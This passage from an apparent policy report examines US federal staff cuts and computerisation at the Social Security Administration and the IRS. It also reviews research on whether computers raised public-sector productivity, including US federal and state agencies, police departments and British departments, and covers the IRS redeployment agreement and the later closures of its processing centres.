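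The biggest row was over telephone service. In October 1988 the agency launched a national free number and routed calls about benefits to a small number of call centres, according to a 1989 hearing of the Senate Aging Committee. At another committee hearing in 1990, a senator reported GAO's finding that one caller in five got a wrong answer that could cost them benefits. The agency said 97 per cent of its answers were correct. Congress then required it to keep telephone access to local offices at the level of September 1989. But in May 1991 some offices still had fewer lines and fewer people to answer them than in September 1989, partly because of the staff cuts, according to GAO's *Telephone Access to Local Field Offices*.

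The agency completed the staff cut on time. GAO's *Social Security Downsizing* (1991) put the savings at $1.9 billion over six years and about $600 million a year after that. It found that overall service had stayed at or near its earlier level because of appointments, telephone claims and better office computers, although processing times and backlogs had grown. Because the agency made the cut through attrition, it lost staff wherever people resigned or retired, and some offices had too few left to maintain their service. The agency lacked the time standards to tell whether to hire more people or move the ones it had.

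According to Dayen, 91 per cent of local offices lost staff between 1985 and 1990, and 64 per cent lost at least a fifth of their staff.

### People who never claimed

Sydney Gordon, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, used this unevenness to estimate an effect that the agency's indicators could not show. Her 2025 study, which Dayen describes, compared counties whose offices lost many staff with those that lost few. After allowing for differences such as population growth and unemployment, she found that a 10 per cent fall in local office staff reduced the number of people receiving Social Security by about 0.06 per cent and SSI by about 0.32 per cent.

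Gordon estimated that the cuts left about 79,000 eligible people nationwide without benefits, 47,000 in Social Security and 32,000 in SSI. That was 8.6 people for each employee who left. The loss was proportionally far larger in SSI, which had only about 4 million recipients, compared with some 39 million on Social Security. Nearly everyone knows about old-age pensions, but people often learned about SSI, or got through its forms, with help from someone in an office. Some may have decided that a small payment was not worth the trouble.

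The estimate assumes that staff losses were close to random. Employees may have been more likely to leave where other jobs were plentiful, and fewer people needed SSI in those places. Gordon's adjustment for unemployment should remove much of that problem, though perhaps not all. A 0.32 per cent change is also small enough for modest errors in the method to matter. Still, the pattern fits GAO's finding that service held up for simple retirement claims but worsened for benefits that needed more staff time.

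The agency's good results are compatible with Gordon's finding. It timed claims from the day people made them and surveyed people who had already dealt with it, so neither measure covered people who gave up on a busy telephone line or never heard of the benefit. A large enough fall in the number of claims could have made the remaining ones quicker to process.

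## What productivity studies of government computing found

The Social Security Administration's new terminals and its staff cuts overlapped, so its own figures could not be used to separate their effects. Economists have tried to get round this by comparing many agencies. If computers made offices more productive, the agencies that added the most computing should have improved the most. The question drew interest because American business had spent heavily on computers with little apparent gain. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

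### Measuring output when nothing is sold

Without prices, statisticians have to count the pieces of work an agency completes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began doing this for the US federal government in 1973. *The Federal Productivity Measurement Program*, by Fisk and Forte, who had both directed the programme, describes how it worked. Each year the Bureau asked every agency with 200 or more employees what it had produced and how much staff time this had taken. By 1994 the figures covered about 2 million employees and more than 2,500 kinds of output, from insurance claims processed to cattle herds tested for brucellosis.

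The Bureau weighted each of these counts by the staff time that one unit had needed in a base year, because a new claim takes far more work than a change of address. It then added up the weighted counts and divided the total by the number of staff. The weights stayed fixed for five years at a time. If the Bureau had updated them every year, an agency that halved the time it spent on a claim would also have halved the claim's weight, and the measure would have shown no gain.

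An invented benefits office with 10 staff, who each work 1,600 hours a year, shows what can go wrong. In the base year, a new claim takes five staff hours and a change of circumstances takes one. Suppose the office then stops checking claimants' evidence and cuts one post. It wrongly refuses 200 people, who claim again, and it counts both claims from each person. Or suppose it keeps its checks but asks claimants to fill in a long form that clerks used to complete with them. This cuts staff time on each new claim from five hours to four, but takes two hours of each claimant's time.

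| | Base year | Checks dropped | Form-filling moved to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims counted (weight 5) | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| Changes counted (weight 1) | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Weighted output | 16,000 | 17,000 | 16,000 |
| Staff | 10 | 9 | 8.75 |
| Output per employee | 1,600 | 1,889 | 1,829 |
| Measured gain | | 18% | 14% |

If the Bureau had counted each claimant only once, the gain from dropping the checks would have been 11 per cent, and even that would have come from doing a worse job. Moving the form-filling to the public saved the staff 2,000 hours and took up 4,000 hours of the public's time, which the calculation leaves out. Dunleavy's *Public Sector Productivity* gives a real-world equivalent of the double counting. A hospital that discharges a patient too early and has to readmit them can count two treatments, while a better hospital counts one.

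The obvious remedy is to adjust output for quality. The British economist Tony Atkinson recommended this in 2005, but it is hard to do well or continuously. Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, prefers to leave quality out unless it drops badly. When he studied the British tax agency, its officials wanted credit for the rise in online filing from about 10 per cent of returns to 84 per cent. He refused because the rest of society had gone online too. His approach keeps the measure simple and hard to manipulate, but it relies on someone noticing when quality has dropped badly.

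### Computers in 44 federal agencies

The best-known test on federal data is Lehr and Lichtenberg's *Computer Use and Productivity Growth in Federal Government Agencies, 1987 to 1992* (1996). They matched the Bureau's figures on output per employee with estimates by Computer Intelligence, a market research firm, of the value of each agency's computers. They had both sets of figures for 44 agencies.

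They then estimated a production function, an equation that relates an organisation's output to what it uses. In the common Cobb-Douglas form, a simple version is Q = A × C^α × X^β × L^γ, where Q is output, C is computers, X is other spending, L is staff and A is everything else that affects efficiency. The exponent α is the elasticity of output with respect to computers, meaning the percentage by which output rises when computers increase by 1 per cent and nothing else changes. Working with growth rates turns the equation into a sum:

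growth in output per employee = constant + α × growth in computers per employee + other terms

The other terms in the version published in 1998, *Computer Use and Productivity Growth in US Federal Government Agencies, 1987–92*, were growth in pay per employee, in other spending per employee and in the number of employees.

Lehr and Lichtenberg estimated an elasticity of about 0.06, so an agency that doubled its computers per employee could expect about 4 per cent more output per employee. In one of their supplementary regressions, the estimate was 0.059 with a standard error of 0.023, which implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.014 to 0.104. The effect is probably not zero, but it could be less than a quarter of the central estimate. The value of an agency's computers predicted its productivity much better than the number of machines did. Growth in personal computers and terminals per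 employee had no clear relationship with output.

Lehr and Lichtenberg concluded that their estimates were consistent with "excess returns" to computers. Returns are excessive when the last dollar's worth of computers an organisation buys brings in more than it costs, which suggests that the organisation should have bought more.

As an invented example, suppose an agency costs $100 million a year to run, values its output at that cost and owns $5 million of computers. With an elasticity of 0.06, 1 per cent more computers, or $50,000 worth, would raise output by 0.06 per cent, or $60,000 a year. Each extra dollar of computers would therefore yield $1.20 a year. If depreciation and interest on that dollar come to 40 cents a year, the excess return is 80 cents. But with an elasticity of 0.014, the bottom of the range, the same dollar yields only 28 cents, which is less than its 40-cent annual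 cost, so the agency has bought too many computers.

The 1996 paper's estimate suggested that computers had returned more than other kinds of capital, but the paper called the results "not conclusive". It claimed more firmly that computers had contributed significantly to output, and that this refuted Solow's paradox for the public sector.

Pay per employee rose faster at agencies that added more computers. Lehr and Lichtenberg thought this fitted the idea that computers increase demand for skilled staff. Pay per employee would also rise if agencies lost their lowest-paid clerks, as the Veterans' Administration did in Philadelphia.

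### Reasons for doubt

The regression's most likely weakness is that a higher workload may lead an agency both to produce more and to acquire more computers. From the start of the programme until 1987, the Bureau asked federal managers why their output per employee had changed. According to Fisk and Forte, the most common answer was a change in workload, followed by automation and other investment. An agency with more claims to process gets more out of the same staff for a while, and it can also make a better case for new equipment. Some of the effect of the extra claims would then appear in the regression as an effect of the computers.

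Leaving out quality could bias the result in either direction. The Social Security Administration let waits for disability decisions and appeals grow in the late 1980s, and an output count does not capture such delays. It would also miss any improvement in the accuracy of payments due to computers.

The sample was also limited to agencies that produced something countable and on which both the Bureau and the market research firm had data. Fisk and Forte warned that even the Bureau's full set of agencies did not represent the whole government, because participation was voluntary and some kinds of work, such as diplomacy, were too hard to measure.

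The government-wide figures also do not fit the result well. Lehr and Lichtenberg found that computer use in their agencies rose dramatically between 1987 and 1992, yet output per employee across all the agencies that the Bureau measured rose by less than 1 per cent. This was partly because the Gulf War disrupted military training in 1991, and output per employee in education and training fell by 14 per cent. The regression also compares agencies with each other, so it can show that heavy buyers of computers did better than light buyers even in a period when most agencies did badly. Still, computers did not transform federal productivity in those years.

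Lee and Perry (1999), in *Are Computers Boosting Productivity?*, ran a similar analysis on the 50 US state governments from 1990 to 1995. They measured output by gross state product, the value of everything a state's economy produces, because the states did not have comparable output counts. The elasticity was 0.016 when they measured computers by market value and 0.028 when they used processing power.

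These numbers imply far larger gains than the federal one, though they look smaller. Suppose a state has an economy of $100 billion and a generous $500 million of government computers. With an elasticity of 0.016, spending another $50 million on computers would add $160 million to the economy every year, or more than three dollars for each dollar spent. It is more likely that prosperous states collected more tax and bought more computers. Lee and Perry tested for this and found no sign of it, but their test relied partly on state employees' wages and the previous year's spending, which prosperity would also affect.

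States with a chief information officer, one official in charge of computing across the state government, did better than the rest. States that left the job to a committee did no better than states with no formal arrangement, but only three states relied on a committee alone and only six had no arrangement. Because the model controlled for lasting differences between states, these results depend on the few that changed their arrangements during the period.

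*Study Shows Government IT Investments Produce Returns* (Kern, 2015) describes a later University of Michigan study of all 50 states from 2001 to 2005, which found that each extra dollar in the chief information officer's budget was associated with $3.49 less in total state spending. Lower spending does not by itself show higher productivity, since a state that cut its services would show the same pattern.

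### What else the agencies changed

In *Productivity and the Enactment of a Macro Culture*, Laudon and Marr (1994) followed three large federal agencies from 1970 to 1990 and found that productivity did not consistently rise in agencies that bought many computers. This suggests that computers alone do not raise productivity.

| Agency | Growth in computer capacity per employee | Staff | Output per employee |
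|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | 58-fold | Peak of 87,000 in 1979, then a fall of 23,000 | Rose after 1982 |
| Internal Revenue Service | 19-fold | Doubled, from 61,000 to 121,000 | Fell after 1982 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation | 350-fold | Rose from 18,000 to 22,000 | Roughly flat |

Laudon and Marr traced the difference to politics. The White House approved the Social Security Administration's modernisation on condition that the agency cut staff, so it had to find new procedures that needed fewer people. The tax agency argued that it needed more computers and more employees, and Congress and the president agreed and gave it both, while nobody asked the FBI to become more productive.

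The story is plausible, and GAO's figures for the first year of the Social Security cut support part of it, since new procedures came much closer to their expected savings than new systems did. The statistics behind it are weaker. Laudon and Marr measured the FBI's output by the number of fingerprints it had on file, although a third of its staff were investigators. They measured Social Security's output by its number of beneficiaries, so a staff cut automatically raised output per employee, no matter how long people waited. Their regressions also explain output per employee partly by workload and staff numbers, the same two figures they used to calculate it. This almost guaranteed a nearly perfect fit, so the fit is little evidence of the computers' effect.

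Police departments offer a better test because there are thousands of them. Garicano and Heaton (2007), in *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, combined surveys of about 8,600 US police agencies between 1987 and 2003 with FBI crime data. They scored each department on how many of nine tasks it used computers for, such as dispatching officers or recording arrests. The average score rose from 0.11 to 0.64. They compared each department with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between places.

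Police departments that computerised did not solve more crimes or have less crime. They grew by about 6 to 9 per cent when they went from computerising none of nine tasks to all nine, and they had more technical support staff and longer training for recruits. Recorded offences rose by about 10 per cent when a department computerised its records. The increase was in crimes such as larceny, which often go unrecorded, with no clear rise in homicide or car theft, which are nearly always reported. This made the departments look less productive, but correcting for it still showed no productivity gain.

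The exception was a group of police departments that had changed how they worked. In 1994 the New York police introduced Compstat, a system that required commanders to explain recent crime patterns in their districts at regular meetings and show how they were responding. Garicano and Heaton identified departments that combined computerised crime analysis with four other practices: problem-solving methods, use of results to set priorities and judge performance, deployment by area, and better-educated officers. The share of reported crimes that led to an arrest was about 2 percentage points higher in these departments, against an average of 22 per cent. None of the five elements had a noticeable effect alone.

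This is the clearest evidence that computers improve results when an organisation changes its work along with its equipment, but it is weaker than the evidence that computers alone did nothing. The survey asked about most of these practices only from 1997, and departments' answers were inconsistent from year to year. Garicano and Heaton therefore had to compare different departments instead of following the same ones through the change. They acknowledge that a well-run department may both adopt Compstat and catch more criminals, which could inflate the estimate. *Police department investments in information technology systems challenges assessing their payoff*, a later attempt to separate the effects of different police technologies, found that even the best available data were too coarse to give meaningful results.

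### Three British departments

For *Growing the Productivity of Government Services* (2013), Dunleavy and Carrera spent five years assembling figures for large British agencies, including customs, tax and social security. Customs did best. In the mid-1990s it introduced a computer system that tracked all imports and exports. It also began choosing which containers to open on the basis of risk and intelligence, instead of opening every 20th or 50th one. Trade grew quickly while staff numbers stayed level until about 2005, and Dunleavy says productivity rose threefold as a result between 1997 and 2008.

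Some of this was luck, because a trade boom raises output per employee wherever staff numbers stay level. Dunleavy notes that US customs would show the same pattern. British customs also came to open far fewer containers than any other customs service in the European Union. This was a real improvement if it chose the right containers to open, but the volume of trade it handled doesn't measure how much contraband got through.

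Tax productivity was flat until the government merged its two tax departments in 2005. The new agency then cut staff from about 115,000 to about 70,000 while taxpayers moved to online forms, and productivity rose sharply. By 2011 it had cut too many staff and was failing to answer 44 per cent of its telephone calls, but the productivity measure did not take unanswered calls into account.

Social security did worst. Its productivity slumped between 1999 and 2004, partly because the Labour government was introducing new benefits that needed more staff. The department had also merged with the employment service in 2001 and rebuilt its work around the telephone, because its leaders did not believe that claimants would use the internet. Calls tripled, and many were from people complaining or asking about cases that the call centre staff knew nothing about. Only 0.5 per cent of customer transactions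 took place online in 2008, although a study soon afterwards found that 51 per cent of claimants had broadband. Dunleavy and Carrera found no growth in social security productivity across two decades, despite heavy spending on computers and several reorganisations, so the savings promised by the Operational Strategy are not visible in this measure.

Dunleavy and Carrera also pooled the three departments' figures for 1999 to 2008. Each extra percentage point of administrative spending that went on computers was associated with productivity about 4.4 index points higher two years later, and computer spending accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in productivity. They used spending on new buildings as a rough sign of major reorganisation, since moving offices usually means rearranging the work, and this spending accounted for 38 per cent. Spending on consultants accounted for 1 per cent.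 The data cover only three departments and a few years for each, so these correlations could easily reflect other differences between customs and social security.

Their work on 147 English hospital trusts found that greater use of computers and better management each went with higher productivity, after adjusting output for cost and quality. But the benefit of computers was smaller where management was better, the reverse of the pattern in police departments. In *Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, Dostie and Jayaraman likewise found little evidence in a nationally representative survey of workplaces that combining computers with reorganisation raised productivity.

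Reorganisation took different forms, with different results. Customs used its computers to stop doing work that achieved little, and the Compstat departments used theirs to decide where officers went. British social security also reorganised repeatedly, but its telephone system generated more work. The long-run federal figures are consistent with this. Finance and accounting had the fastest growth of the 24 functions that the Bureau measured. Its output per employee rose by 3.8 per cent a year from 1967 to 1994, nearly tripling, compared with 1.1 per cent a year across all functions. Fisk and Forte attribute the growth in finance and accounting to new accounting systems and large-scale automation, including the electronic transfer of funds, which removed the need to print and post cheques.

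### The end of the federal statistics

The federal programme ended too early to measure the internet's effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics ended it in 1996 because of budget cuts, and the last year of data was 1994. The bureau had ended a smaller programme for state and local government in 1994. The postal service is the only part of the federal government whose productivity it still measures, according to its *Previous Research*, last updated in September 2026.

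Most countries' national accounts assume that government output equals the cost of producing it. Measured productivity therefore never changes, whatever an agency buys or however badly it performs. Britain moved away from this method after Atkinson's review. Its statisticians now count activities and weight each by its cost, so a tax that is ten times as expensive to collect counts for ten times as much.

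Departments have often resisted measurement. Dunleavy and Carrera describe them as failing to collect figures or changing the definitions so often that no long data series could develop. New Zealand's Productivity Commission published two reports on measuring government productivity in 2018, but some departments in a related Australian project still feared the consequences, according to the London School of Economics.

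The Productivity Institute (2023), a British research body, judged that a decade of cost-cutting had raised public sector productivity in the short term but that further gains from cost-cutting would be harder to find. It urged agencies to change their structures and build the capacity to adopt new technology. In the United States, an agency that adopts AI can still count its own claims and staff, but no official data series shows whether the time its employees save turns into more completed work.

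## The US tax agency's redeployment agreement, 1990 to 1997, and later closures

Despite the computers it had bought since 1970, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still relied on clerks in ten service centres to type in the figures from paper returns. Its next modernisation programme aimed to make tax returns paperless, and the agency expected scanners and electronic filing to remove most of this work. In 1990 it promised its permanent staff that anyone whose job disappeared would have the chance to retrain and stay employed at the same grade. It then negotiated binding rules with its union, whereas in 1961 its effort to avoid layoffs had been only a management policy.

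GAO's *Lessons Learned From IRS' Initial Experience in Redeploying Employees* (1997) covers what happened next, based on an analysis of agency-wide staffing records and interviews with 188 redeployed employees and 54 supervisors at eight sites. Few other job guarantees in government computerisation have had such close outside scrutiny.

### The promise and the rules

In December 1993 the IRS estimated that its plans would eliminate more than 19,600 jobs in the service centres and 4,600 in the district offices, and displace over 1,100 managers and support staff. Together these made up about a fifth of its 131,000 employees. Officials thought they could still keep the promise because some employees would leave through attrition and the agency would fill jobs due to be cut with fixed-term staff, whom the promise did not cover. They also expected Congress to fund more staff in customer service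 and compliance (checking returns and collecting unpaid tax).

The agency had been negotiating the treatment of displaced staff one project at a time. In November 1993 it agreed a single set of rules, the Redeployment Understanding, with the National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU). When a job that would survive modernisation fell vacant, the agency generally had to fill it in this order:

1. Eligible volunteers moved across at the same grade, or accepted a lower one, in order of their length of federal service. People within commuting distance came first.
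2. If too few volunteered, the agency could order eligible staff within commuting distance to move, starting with the least senior.
3. Instead of ordering anyone to move, it could hold a competition open to staff across the agency.
4. It could recruit from outside only if no eligible employee applied.

A council with two members from each side and a neutral fifth member settled disputes. Either side could end the agreement at any time.

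### Why the rules misfired

The agreement covered far more people than were in danger of displacement. Of 50,580 service centre employees in January 1994, 47,317 were eligible to move, all except fixed-term and temporary staff and criminal investigators. According to IRS officials, the union would not agree to limit eligibility to particular jobs because the agency had not decided how many posts of each kind it would need. The union's view was reasonable, since it expected modernisation to affect every job in the centres. But the agency did not expect to displace large numbers of processing staff until fiscal year 1997 at the earliest, when its new scanning system was due.

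Congress then provided $405 million for the equivalent of 6,238 extra full-time employees in fiscal year 1995, mostly in compliance and customer service. By the end of that September the agency had filled 5,470 of the new jobs, 4,325 of them with existing staff. Many came from the processing divisions, which still had tens of millions of paper returns to handle and so had to replace the staff who left. GAO's staffing tables allow a full count of the permanent employees in those divisions.

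| Permanent processing staff | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the year | 18,282 | 14,496 |
| Left the IRS | −2,997 | −1,663 |
| Moved to other parts of the IRS | −1,182 | −1,872 |
| Came from other parts of the IRS | +385 | +397 |
| New recruits | +14 | +3,872 |
| Net changes between temporary and permanent status | −6 | +1,562 |
| At the end of the year | 14,496 | 16,792 |

Over the two years, 3,054 people moved out of processing to other parts of the agency, another 4,660 permanent employees left the IRS altogether, and 3,886 new people joined. Redeployment therefore accounted for about two in five of the departures. GAO set the number redeployed beside the number hired, which makes redeployment look responsible for all the hiring. Even without the agreement, the agency would have had to hire many people to keep processing paper.

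The agency also gave most of the replacements permanent jobs, because fixed-term appointments could last only four years and it might need these clerks for longer. The new recruits were therefore eligible for redeployment too. After moving more than 3,000 people to more secure jobs, the agency had only about 1,500 fewer permanent staff in the positions it planned to abolish.

Most of the extra cost was in training. When a clerk left processing for a compliance job, the agency had to train the clerk for the new job and a recruit for the old one. Until December 1994 it did not limit how often someone could move, so some people trained for two or more new jobs. In part of fiscal year 1995, one service centre spent 92,086 more hours on training than in the same period a year earlier, an increase of 24 per cent. At another, training costs rose by a third in six months.

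Filling posts by seniority made the training longer. Staff in the adjustments branches already corrected taxpayers' accounts, but dealt with people by letter. The new customer service units did much the same work by telephone, so an adjustments clerk needed little more than practice in handling calls. But under the rules, a mail handler with longer federal service had first claim on the post and had to learn the accounts, the computer system and the telephone work. Managers could not avoid this by ordering experienced staff to move, because forced moves had to start with the newest employee in the area, who was likely to know least. Before the agreement took effect, the Fresno centre in California had moved 137 staff with related experience into its first customer service unit.

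Under the agreement, staff also left some offices before the agency was ready to close them. About 5,500 district staff at 29 telephone sites became eligible in November 1993, although 27 of the sites were not due to close until October 1999. The agency had closed 11 of them by 1996. Officials blamed high attrition, and GAO thought early redeployment was at least partly responsible. Of the 240 people working at a Brooklyn site in January 1994, 108 had moved to other jobs by that December and 18 had left the IRS. The site closed that October.

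### Lower output, for a while

GAO interviewed 24 supervisors who had lost staff. Of these, 18 said their unit's volume of work had fallen and 10 said service to taxpayers had got worse. They mentioned growing backlogs and slower answers to calls and letters. The agency had not eliminated any of the 412 posts their staff had left, and it planned to refill 350 of them. Of the 30 supervisors who gained staff, 10 reported lower volume and 16 said it had risen or stayed the same.

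According to the agency's figures, the accuracy of the data that clerks typed from returns also fell, from 95.84 per cent in 1994 to 93.93 per cent in 1995, and the processing divisions used 40 per cent more overtime in the 1995 filing season than in 1994. The agency's internal auditors partly blamed the loss of between 1,400 and 1,800 experienced processing staff. They also blamed two unrelated problems, an increase in the number of taxpayers filing on paper and the failure of scanners to keep up with the simplest tax form.

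An IRS study found that processing staff were 20 per cent more productive in their second filing season than in their first, which allows a rough estimate of the output lost when experienced staff left. If novices replaced 1,400 to 1,800 people with one season's experience, the loss was equivalent to the work of about 230 to 300 people, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the staff in the processing divisions. The true loss was probably larger, because many of those who left had more experience and other staff had to stop work to train the newcomers. Even so, it looks manageable for a transfer on this scale.

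The loss was worse in specialised work. In one district, the staff who resolved difficult taxpayer problems took two to three years to become efficient. After many of the experienced ones moved to compliance, the staff went from completing 0.5 cases an hour to 0.2.

### How the redeployed staff got on

GAO interviewed 188 redeployed employees, who had been in their new jobs for an average of 11 months. Of these, 131 were satisfied and 32 were dissatisfied. The satisfied employees often mentioned more interesting work. GAO also interviewed 30 supervisors who had gained staff, and 26 were satisfied with them. The supervisors rated 320 of 346 newcomers as at least "fully successful", the minimum acceptable standard. GAO did not choose its interviewees at random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole agency.

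Staff who moved into unfamiliar work had more difficulty than those who moved into related work. At one service centre, trainees from unrelated jobs failed tests more than twice as often as those from related jobs. More than half of the trainees from unrelated jobs were still in on-the-job training nearly four months after their classes ended, while all those from related jobs had finished within three months. In one district, 6 of 25 trainees for a job auditing tax returns failed the second phase of their on-the-job training twice, and another district sent 12 of 150 redeployed employees back to their old jobs. Of the 184 people who answered a question about basic skills, 54 said they had needed help with subjects such as maths or language, and 46 of those 54 received at least some.

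Clerks could therefore learn quite different work, but the cost depended heavily on what they already knew. Some supervisors said they had been told to give redeployed staff as much training as necessary, although the agreement promised only one further attempt. About half of the 188 employees reported problems with the training, the information about their options or the help with finding a job.

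### The union's objection

The NTEU told GAO that its study was "flawed in its design". The union argued that GAO could not show the agreement had caused premature moves and inefficiency without comparing it with another way of filling the jobs, such as ordinary competition. It added that forcing the best-qualified people to move would have hurt morale, and that their moves would also have left vacancies.

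GAO replied that it wanted the agency to move people when their jobs were about to be eliminated, and to give priority to those who already did related work. It was not proposing ordinary competition, which could also select people without relevant experience. It had not estimated the results of its proposal because any estimate would have been "highly speculative".

The union was right about productivity, since GAO's evidence does not separate the effect of the rules from the effects of the funding shortage, the new recruits Congress had paid for or the failing scanners. The closest comparison is the IRS's finding that the share of permanent staff transferring out of processing rose at eight of the ten centres in 1995, with much larger increases at centres that were due to stop processing returns. This suggests that the prospect of losing their jobs influenced people's decisions to move,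 but it does not measure the effect on output. GAO's evidence that people moved too early is much stronger, because it rests on the IRS's own closure dates and staffing records.

The IRS accepted that people had moved too soon but argued that this would have mattered less if modernisation had kept to schedule. It added that if it had filled the new compliance jobs from outside, many more people would still have been in jobs that were due to disappear. This is a serious point, because an agency can only redeploy people when it has vacancies, and Congress decided when the IRS had them. GAO's alternative works best where a task moves from one office to another and the staff move with it. The compliance jobs were largely additional work, so the agency had to hire new people whichever way it filled them. The rules influenced how much training this took.

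### The guarantee withdrawn

The vacancies did not last. Congress cut the agency's funding in fiscal year 1996, and the budget fell by a further $342 million to $7 billion the following year, according to Government Executive's *IRS Cuts Delayed* (1996). Congress had lost patience with the modernisation programme. The National Commission on Restructuring the Internal Revenue Service's *IRS Restructuring Commission's Final Report* (1997) reproduces Congress's findings that the agency had spent $2.5 billion and was still handling 14 billion pieces of paper each tax season.

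In July 1996 the IRS told the union that it planned layoffs. It ended the Redeployment Understanding on 23 August, saying it could no longer guarantee everyone another job. That October it cancelled the scanning system that was going to replace the processing clerks.

The layoffs threatened different people from those the agreement had mostly helped. According to the Federal Service Impasses Panel's *Department of the Treasury, Internal Revenue Service* (1997), they were most likely to affect headquarters, regional and district office staff, while the service centres were safe. The IRS told the arbitrator in this case that the agreement had been "an impediment" to helping the employees now at risk. That is plausible, since a vacancy open to nearly everyone by seniority could easily go to a senior person whose job was safe. But the agency's other claim, that the agreement had offered the at-risk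 staff no protection, is hard to reconcile with GAO's list of eligible employees, which included staff at headquarters, in the regional offices and in the computing and administrative functions.

The IRS agreed with GAO's recommendations for any future redeployment, but GAO later closed them as not implemented because the agency no longer had a redeployment scheme.

### How 5,000 job cuts ended without mass layoffs

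The plan initially involved cutting 5,000 jobs, according to Government Executive's *IRS Cancels 500 Layoffs* (1997). Congress barred the agency from reorganising its field offices before March 1997 and required it to justify any layoffs first. Meanwhile, the union negotiated buyouts of up to $25,000 for people who resigned or retired. According to Route Fifty's *IRS and union come to terms on buyout plan* (1996), employees in safe jobs could also take a buyout if leaving opened a post for someone whose job was at risk.

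The agency and the union still had to agree on how to conduct the layoffs. In March 1997 they were deadlocked on more than 60 points, and up to 1,600 people could lose their jobs, according to Government Executive's *Panel to Impose IRS RIF Plan* (1997). The Federal Service Impasses Panel, which settles deadlocks between federal agencies and unions, appointed an arbitrator to choose between the two sides' final offers on each of the 56 remaining issues. On the first, the arbitrator sided with the union and limited the agreement to this one round of layoffs, so the agency would have to negotiate again before any further round. The decision came on 11 August 1997, according to OPM's *Labor-Management Relations, Index of Decisions*, more than a year after the agency had announced its plans.

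The legal process gave these employees time, unlike the Denver tax staff in 1985, whose temporary move ended long before their case was decided. While the two sides argued, people took buyouts, retired early or changed jobs. By October the number of planned layoffs had fallen to 500, and the agency cancelled those too. It needed staff because President Clinton had promised better service, including a 24-hour telephone line, after Senate hearings into the agency's alleged mismanagement. It moved the 500 into customer service and similar work. Government Executive's account of the end of the dispute does not mention any layoffs going ahead.

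The agency's workforce nonetheless fell from the equivalent of 112,069 full-time employees in fiscal year 1995 to an estimated 102,926 in 1997, according to GAO's *IRS' Field Office Restructuring in Michigan* (1997). The agency was also eliminating 2,371 field posts and adding 1,312 others, often in different places. It expected this to save $138 million by 2001, but planned to spend the money on more staff to answer calls and collect tax, so total payroll would not fall.

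The agency avoided layoffs, but it did not keep everyone at their grade as it had promised in 1990. When it closed a telephone site in Detroit in September 1996, it moved 60 of the staff to its other site in the city, which was itself due to close in 1999. Seventeen of them had held higher grades and had to take telephone jobs that were normally grade 7, though they would have priority for posts at their old grade. Taxpayers may not have suffered from the consolidation. Nationally, the agency answered 51 per cent of calls to its free lines in early 1997, up from 21 per cent a year earlier.

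### Electronic filing and the end of the centres

Paper returns declined about a decade later than the IRS had planned. In 1998 Congress set a goal of having 80 per cent of returns filed electronically by 2007. The agency began reducing its processing centres from ten to five in 2002, and in September 2016 it announced that it would keep only two, Kansas City and Ogden, Utah. In the 2021 filing season taxpayers filed 94 per cent of individual returns electronically.

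The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's independent auditor, tracked the second round of closures. Its report *A Strategy Is Needed to Address Hiring Shortages* (2020) covers the Cincinnati centre, which had 1,810 permanent employees when the agency announced its closure. By October 2019, the agency had laid off 49 of them, and the other 1,761 had taken voluntary separation, found another job in the IRS or left for other reasons. The report does not separate those who stayed in the IRS from those who left, so it is impossible to tell how well redeployment worked there.

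The figures for Fresno are better. TIGTA's *Plans to Close the Austin Tax Processing Center Should Be Halted* (2022) gives the following figures for October 2021, just after processing ended.

| Fresno's permanent employees | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In post when the agency announced the closure | 2,985 | 100% |
| Moved to continuing jobs in the IRS | 1,428 | 48% |
| Left | 1,445 | 48% |
| Still waiting for an outcome | 112 | 4% |

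The half who left did so over five years, and many might have gone anyway. In the two years covered by GAO's tables, about a quarter of permanent processing staff left the IRS. At a similar rate, Fresno would have lost roughly half its workforce to ordinary turnover over five years. The long notice probably did as much to limit layoffs as any payment.

The agency and the union negotiated the terms of the Fresno closure and revised them when the COVID-19 pandemic began. The agency offered early retirement and buyouts in the summer of 2020 and again in the spring of 2021. The maximum buyout was $25,000, the same as in 1996, although consumer prices had risen by about two-thirds. Paid departures have remained a main tool of the agency. By May 2025, it had recorded only 294 termination notices, compared with 25,386 employees leaving or accepting an incentive to leave, according to TIGTA (2025).

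Under an IRS notice (2021), Fresno staff who wanted to stay at the agency could also swap jobs with someone elsewhere in it who wanted to leave. The person leaving then qualified for the buyout or early retirement, and the Fresno employee kept a job. But employees had to find a qualified partner themselves, through a bulletin board they could read only on the agency's own computers.

Other jobs were available on the same site. The agency's 2020 flier for Fresno staff, *Opportunities we are working for you!*, listed more than 200 customer service posts, 250 tax examining posts and over 150 in a new unit that would handle the remaining mail. A Reskilling Academy trained people for customer service and tax examining work and placed those who passed. By October 2021 it had 270 graduates, who made up about a fifth of the people who found new jobs in the agency. The Fresno plan was closer than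 the 1993 agreement to what GAO had recommended in 1997, because it concentrated on people whose jobs had a known end date.

### Clerks in the wrong city

Kansas City and Ogden, the two remaining centres, could not find enough staff. In 2019 they hired 2,058 of the 4,083 people they wanted for the filing season. Total paper volumes were falling, but the two centres were taking over the work of those that closed, and the agency expected their peak staffing needs to rise from 4,954 in 2020 to 7,593 in 2025. The jobs were low paid, and in January 2021 the IRS still had 1,225 employees earning less than $15 an hour.

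At the end of July 2021 the agency had 11.8 million paper returns waiting to be processed, up from 4.8 million a year earlier. The pandemic caused much of this backlog by shutting the centres for more than two months in 2020 and making recruitment harder. But the agency was already short of staff, and permanent closures had left it fewer places to send surplus work. In 2021 the Fresno, Kansas City and Ogden centres sent 1.7 million individual returns to the centre in Austin, Texas, which was due to close next.

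The IRS had forecast that closing Cincinnati would save $97.2 million over five years, but TIGTA cut this to $40.7 million after counting higher closure costs, mostly for the unit that stayed behind to deal with mail. The agency had also let its remaining paper equipment age. Its mail-sorting machines were 20 years old and could not reliably detect cheques in envelopes. The IRS estimated that delays in depositing cheques in 2021 cost $56 million, while replacing or rebuilding the equipment would have cost at most $650,000.

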